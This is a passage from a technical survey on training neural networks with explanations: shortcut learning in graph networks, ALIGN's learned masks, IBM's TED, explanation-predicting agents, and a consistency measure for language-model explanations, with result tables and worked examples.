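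This conflict is unavoidable when a shortcut predicts the training labels well. If the test data contain the same shortcut, giving it up may even cost accuracy, so the benefit of the right explanation should mainly appear where the shortcut is missing. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning* tested this case with the loss

L_e = Σ_j (1 − e_j) · s_j² / Σ_j s_j²

where e_j is 1 for nodes marked as relevant and 0 for all others, and s_j is the gradient at node j. If a marked node has a gradient of 1 and an unmarked one has a gradient of 3, the loss is 9/10. Halving both gradients leaves it at 9/10. Without the denominator, the network could reduce the loss by shrinking every gradient, including those of the relevant nodes.

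In the training set of coloured graphs, each graph had an extra node, purple for one class and cyan for the other. The test graphs had no such node, so only the motifs identified the class. The second dataset consisted of handwritten digits converted to graphs. The colour of certain image patches identified the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for four types of graph network, averaged over five runs.

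| Network | Coloured graphs, labels only | Coloured graphs, with marked nodes | Digits, labels only | Digits, with marked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 | 71.2 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| GIN | 52.9 | 74.2 | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| GAT | 50.9 | 74.3 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which is evidence that the predictions themselves depended less on the shortcut. But the standard deviation with marked coloured graphs was between 18 and 21 percentage points, so the method was unreliable. (The 0.2 for GIN is well below the 10 per cent expected from guessing and may be a misprint for 20.) Training worked better if it began with a few epochs on the explanation loss alone. This fits the account of conflicting gradients, since the network doesn't learn the shortcut first.

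Tao and Shokri propose a different remedy for images. They insert a mapping layer between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that classifies them, then alternate between two updates. The first update trains the whole network on the labels. For the second, they hide everything outside the marked region, extract features from what remains, and train only the mapping layer to turn the full image's features into those of the marked region. The two losses can still conflict in the mapping layer, because both train it, but the explanation loss no longer changes the feature extractor.

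Tao and Shokri checked what the networks had learned by testing them on new shapes that followed the same rule, rather than by using attributions. Networks trained to tell whether a triangle points up or down were tested on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. With 50 training images, split equally between the classes, accuracy on the pentagons was 71 per cent with labels only, 60 per cent with an older gradient-based joint loss and 83 per cent with the two-stage method. In another test, networks trained to distinguish foxes from cats by the shape of their heads had to classify plain triangles and circles. With 1,000 unbalanced training images, the two-stage method scored slightly lower than labels only, at 82.5 per cent compared with 83.4 per cent.

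These tests check only whether the prediction depends on the marked evidence. The two-stage method uses explanations during training but does not output any, so a user gets a better classifier but no explanations of its answers.

### The harm from poor masks

A network that follows a bad explanation can lose accuracy. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Attribution to Action* that leaving a relevant feature out of a mask can raise the lowest achievable error on data like the training data, but never lower it. For example, if a value is the sum of two independent features with a variance of 1 each, a model given both can predict it exactly. If the mask hides one, the mean squared error is at least 1. If a mask includes the background, the model may also rely on details that change from one dataset to another.

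Hong and colleagues took the poor masks in their experiments from a segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), rather than from people. SAM divides an image into regions without information about the classification task, and its mask for a photograph of dogs may cover mainly the surroundings. The team trained classifiers on four sets of photographs so that the classifiers' gradient-based attributions would match different masks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

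| Target for the attributions | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM masks | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of the image | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned masks (ALIGN) | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Hong and colleagues write that the fixed masks improved performance, but SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four datasets, though only very slightly on VOC2007 and Caltech101. On VOC2007, matching the attributions to pixel brightness worked as well as matching them to the learned masks, even though brightness is hardly an explanation. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right reasons, since the auxiliary loss may help in some other way.

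Although predictions became worse with SAM masks, the explanations' sufficiency scores improved on all four datasets, for instance from 34.6 to 26.4 on SUN09. Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the correct class falls when the classifier sees only the highlighted region, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness, which measures the fall after removing the highlighted region, improved on two datasets and worsened on the other two.

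ALIGN, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, learns its masks from the task. A second network, the masker, outputs a mask, and its main loss is

L_mask = (f(x in mask) − f(x outside mask) − 1)²

where f is the classifier's probability for the correct class. If this probability is 0.9 for the masked region and 0.2 for the rest of the image, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The masker and the classifier take turns, and the classifier also learns to match its attributions to the latest masks. Like co-training, ALIGN obtains its explanation targets from the labels instead of from annotators.

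The masker sees the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so the two could in principle develop a code in which the mask itself encodes the answer. A purely private code is less likely because an ordinary classifier still reached 81.1 per cent on LabelMe when Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside the learned masks, compared with 75.1 per cent when they used SAM's masks. In a separate comparison of plausibility by four volunteers, the learned masks won by a modest margin, 149 to 115.

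ALIGN's classifier receives the full image, so its final prediction does not pass through the mask. Still, training on the masks appears to have changed what the classifier relies on. When trained on one set of photographs and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations. In one of the other four, it was 65.8 per cent accurate, compared with 73.4 per cent for ordinary training.

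### Explanations as a second label

Marking regions works only if people can understand the input. In one dataset on smell, each molecule comes with about 5,000 chemical features, and few users could say which of them make it unpleasant. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, therefore ask the people who will use a model to explain the training labels in their own terms. The model then learns to predict a label y and an explanation e for each input x. The researchers, who work at IBM, call this approach Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) and write its goal as

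p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

They describe several ways to do this:

- A classifier can treat every combination of label and explanation as a separate class.
- A multi-task network can have one output for the label and another for the explanation.
- A network can represent each input as a list of numbers, find the most similar training examples and average their labels and explanations.

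For the last of these, an extra loss brings together examples with similar labels or explanations and separates the others. The loss for a pair is 1 − cos if the two examples should be close and max(cos − m, 0) if they should be far apart, where cos is the cosine similarity of their lists and m is a margin. With a similarity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.25, a pair that belongs together adds 0.2 to the loss, and a pair that doesn't adds 0.55.

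In the smell data, the label was how pleasant a molecule smells, and the explanation was 19 other ratings, such as sour, musky and burnt, averaged over 49 people. In a skin cancer dataset, a non-expert sorted images of three diagnoses into 47 groups of similar-looking images, and each image's group served as its explanation. Codella and colleagues report that models learned such explanations reliably and that accuracy also improved in some cases.

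TED scores an explanation against the one a person gave. Codella and colleagues say that they want to reproduce human reasoning and do not probe the model's own. Their loss therefore rewards a convincing explanation. Such an explanation may correctly describe the input, since a molecule can really smell burnt, without correctly describing the calculation that led to the label.

Whether the prediction depends on the explanation varies with the implementation. In the multi-task network, deleting the explanation output after training leaves every predicted label unchanged. With combined classes, the label and explanation always match a pair from the training data because each class is such a pair, but this doesn't make one the reason for the other. The nearest-neighbour version comes closest to a faithful account because its prediction is an average over the retrieved examples. If three equally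 weighted neighbours have pleasantness ratings of 60, 70 and 80, the predicted pleasantness is 70. Their ratings for "burnt" do not enter this average, although they influenced which examples the network learned to treat as similar.

### Agents that learn to explain

An explanation output can also change a model's behaviour even when nothing forces the model to use that output. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022), simulated agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be green and the others purple, while every shape and texture occurred twice. An agent therefore had to compare all four objects before choosing.

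The agents learned from rewards for correct choices. Some also had to predict sentences that the environment generated during training. Before a choice, these sentences described the relevant properties of an object, and afterwards they explained why the choice was right or wrong. Agents that predicted these sentences solved more than 90 per cent of the problems in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional world. The other agents learned only part of the task in two dimensions and performed near chance in three dimensions.

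Sentences unrelated to the current room gave no benefit, and sentences about the room that ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less than those that responded to it. Giving agents the explanations as an input instead of a target did not help, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can ignore an input more easily. They also mention that Hase and Bansal (2021) found no improvement from explanation targets in language tasks, so the benefit is not general.

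One experiment tested whether explanations can determine which feature an agent uses when several fit the training data equally well. During training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents that had learned to predict sentences about only one of the features chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time.

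The reward did not favour shape over colour, so the difference came from the explanations. MEGAN has a similar ambiguity when a green motif with no effect accompanies every blue one, and neither of its losses can resolve it. The agents had the advantage that they could learn what each word referred to, because particular colours, shapes and textures appeared in new combinations and only the uniqueness of the three features always coincided. The experiment is small, with three training runs per condition, but the effect is large.

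The result shows that learning to explain can change what a model relies on, but not that the model's explanations report what it relied on. The loss compared each sentence with a true statement about the objects, never with the agent's reason for choosing. An agent trained only on sentences about shape would probably mention shape even when it chose by colour. The sentence also does not directly influence the choice, because the agent produces them through separate outputs from the same internal memory.

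### Language models that justify their answers

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to explain both why a hotel review was genuine and why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's positive language. Each is plausible alone, but the same evidence can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

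Their measure of prediction-explanation consistency compares the probabilities of the same explanation e under opposite answers:

C(e) = log [M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a)]

M is the model's probability, q is the question, a is its answer and ¬a is the opposite answer. If the model is equally likely to give the explanation for either answer, the score is 0. The probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so Zhao and Daumé use Bayes' rule to rewrite the score in terms of the answers:

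C′(e) = log (O_with / O_without)

O_with is the model's odds for its own answer (the probability of a divided by that of ¬a) after it has read the explanation. O_without is the same ratio when the model sees only the question. The score is therefore how much the explanation raises the model's log-odds for its answer. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 without the explanation and 0.97 with it, the score is ln(32.3/4) = 2.1. If the probability instead falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score is ln(1.5/4) = −1.0. Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

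They trained three open models from 2023 and 2024 to classify hotel and product reviews as genuine or fake, then tested them. The share of inconsistent explanations was 62 per cent for Yi-1.5, 75 per cent for Llama-2 and 86 per cent for Mistral. These shares may be too high, because a model trained to classify reviews can be very confident, and adding any analysis to the prompt may lower that confidence. If the probability of its answer falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is −1.7, even though that answer is still very likely. Rewording the prompt also changed the ranking of the explanations, with rank correlations between about 0.2 and 0.6.

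To improve the scores, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review and answer. They paired explanations from the top of the ranking with ones from the bottom, and trained a copy of the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring explanation more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The table shows the average consistency before and after this training. The last three columns show results from a simulatability test like the one for graphs. They give the F1 score of a student model that learned to predict the original model's answers from 10 or 20 examples.

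| Model and reviews | Consistency before | Consistency after | Student: answers only | Student: with earlier explanations | Student: with improved explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
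| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Consistency rose in every case, although three of the six averages remained below zero. The students also improved in every case, which suggests that the new explanations contained more information about how the model decides. But the level of the consistency score is a poor guide to how much of this information the explanations contain. Mistral's original explanations of hotel reviews averaged −5.6 for consistency and still raised the student's score by almost 11 points.

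The training rewards an explanation for raising the model's confidence in its own answer. A true account of the model's reasons should raise it, which is why Zhao and Daumé call consistency a necessary condition for faithfulness. Other texts can raise it too, and an explanation that merely repeats the answer would probably score well. In one of their examples, the model's original explanation of a genuine hotel review began with the reasons and scored −2.7. The improved one began by stating that the review is truthful and scored 2.0. It also misquoted the guest as complaining about a "gift" of windows, where the review has "view", and the reward does not check for such errors.

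In this set-up, the original model answers first and the retrained copy then writes the explanation, so improving the explanations does not change the answers. The answer would depend on the explanation if a model explained first and then answered from the explanation alone. But Zhao and Daumé note that earlier systems of this kind still gave inconsistent explanations or learned to give plausible ones, and that a model which also sees the question may not use its explanation when it answers.
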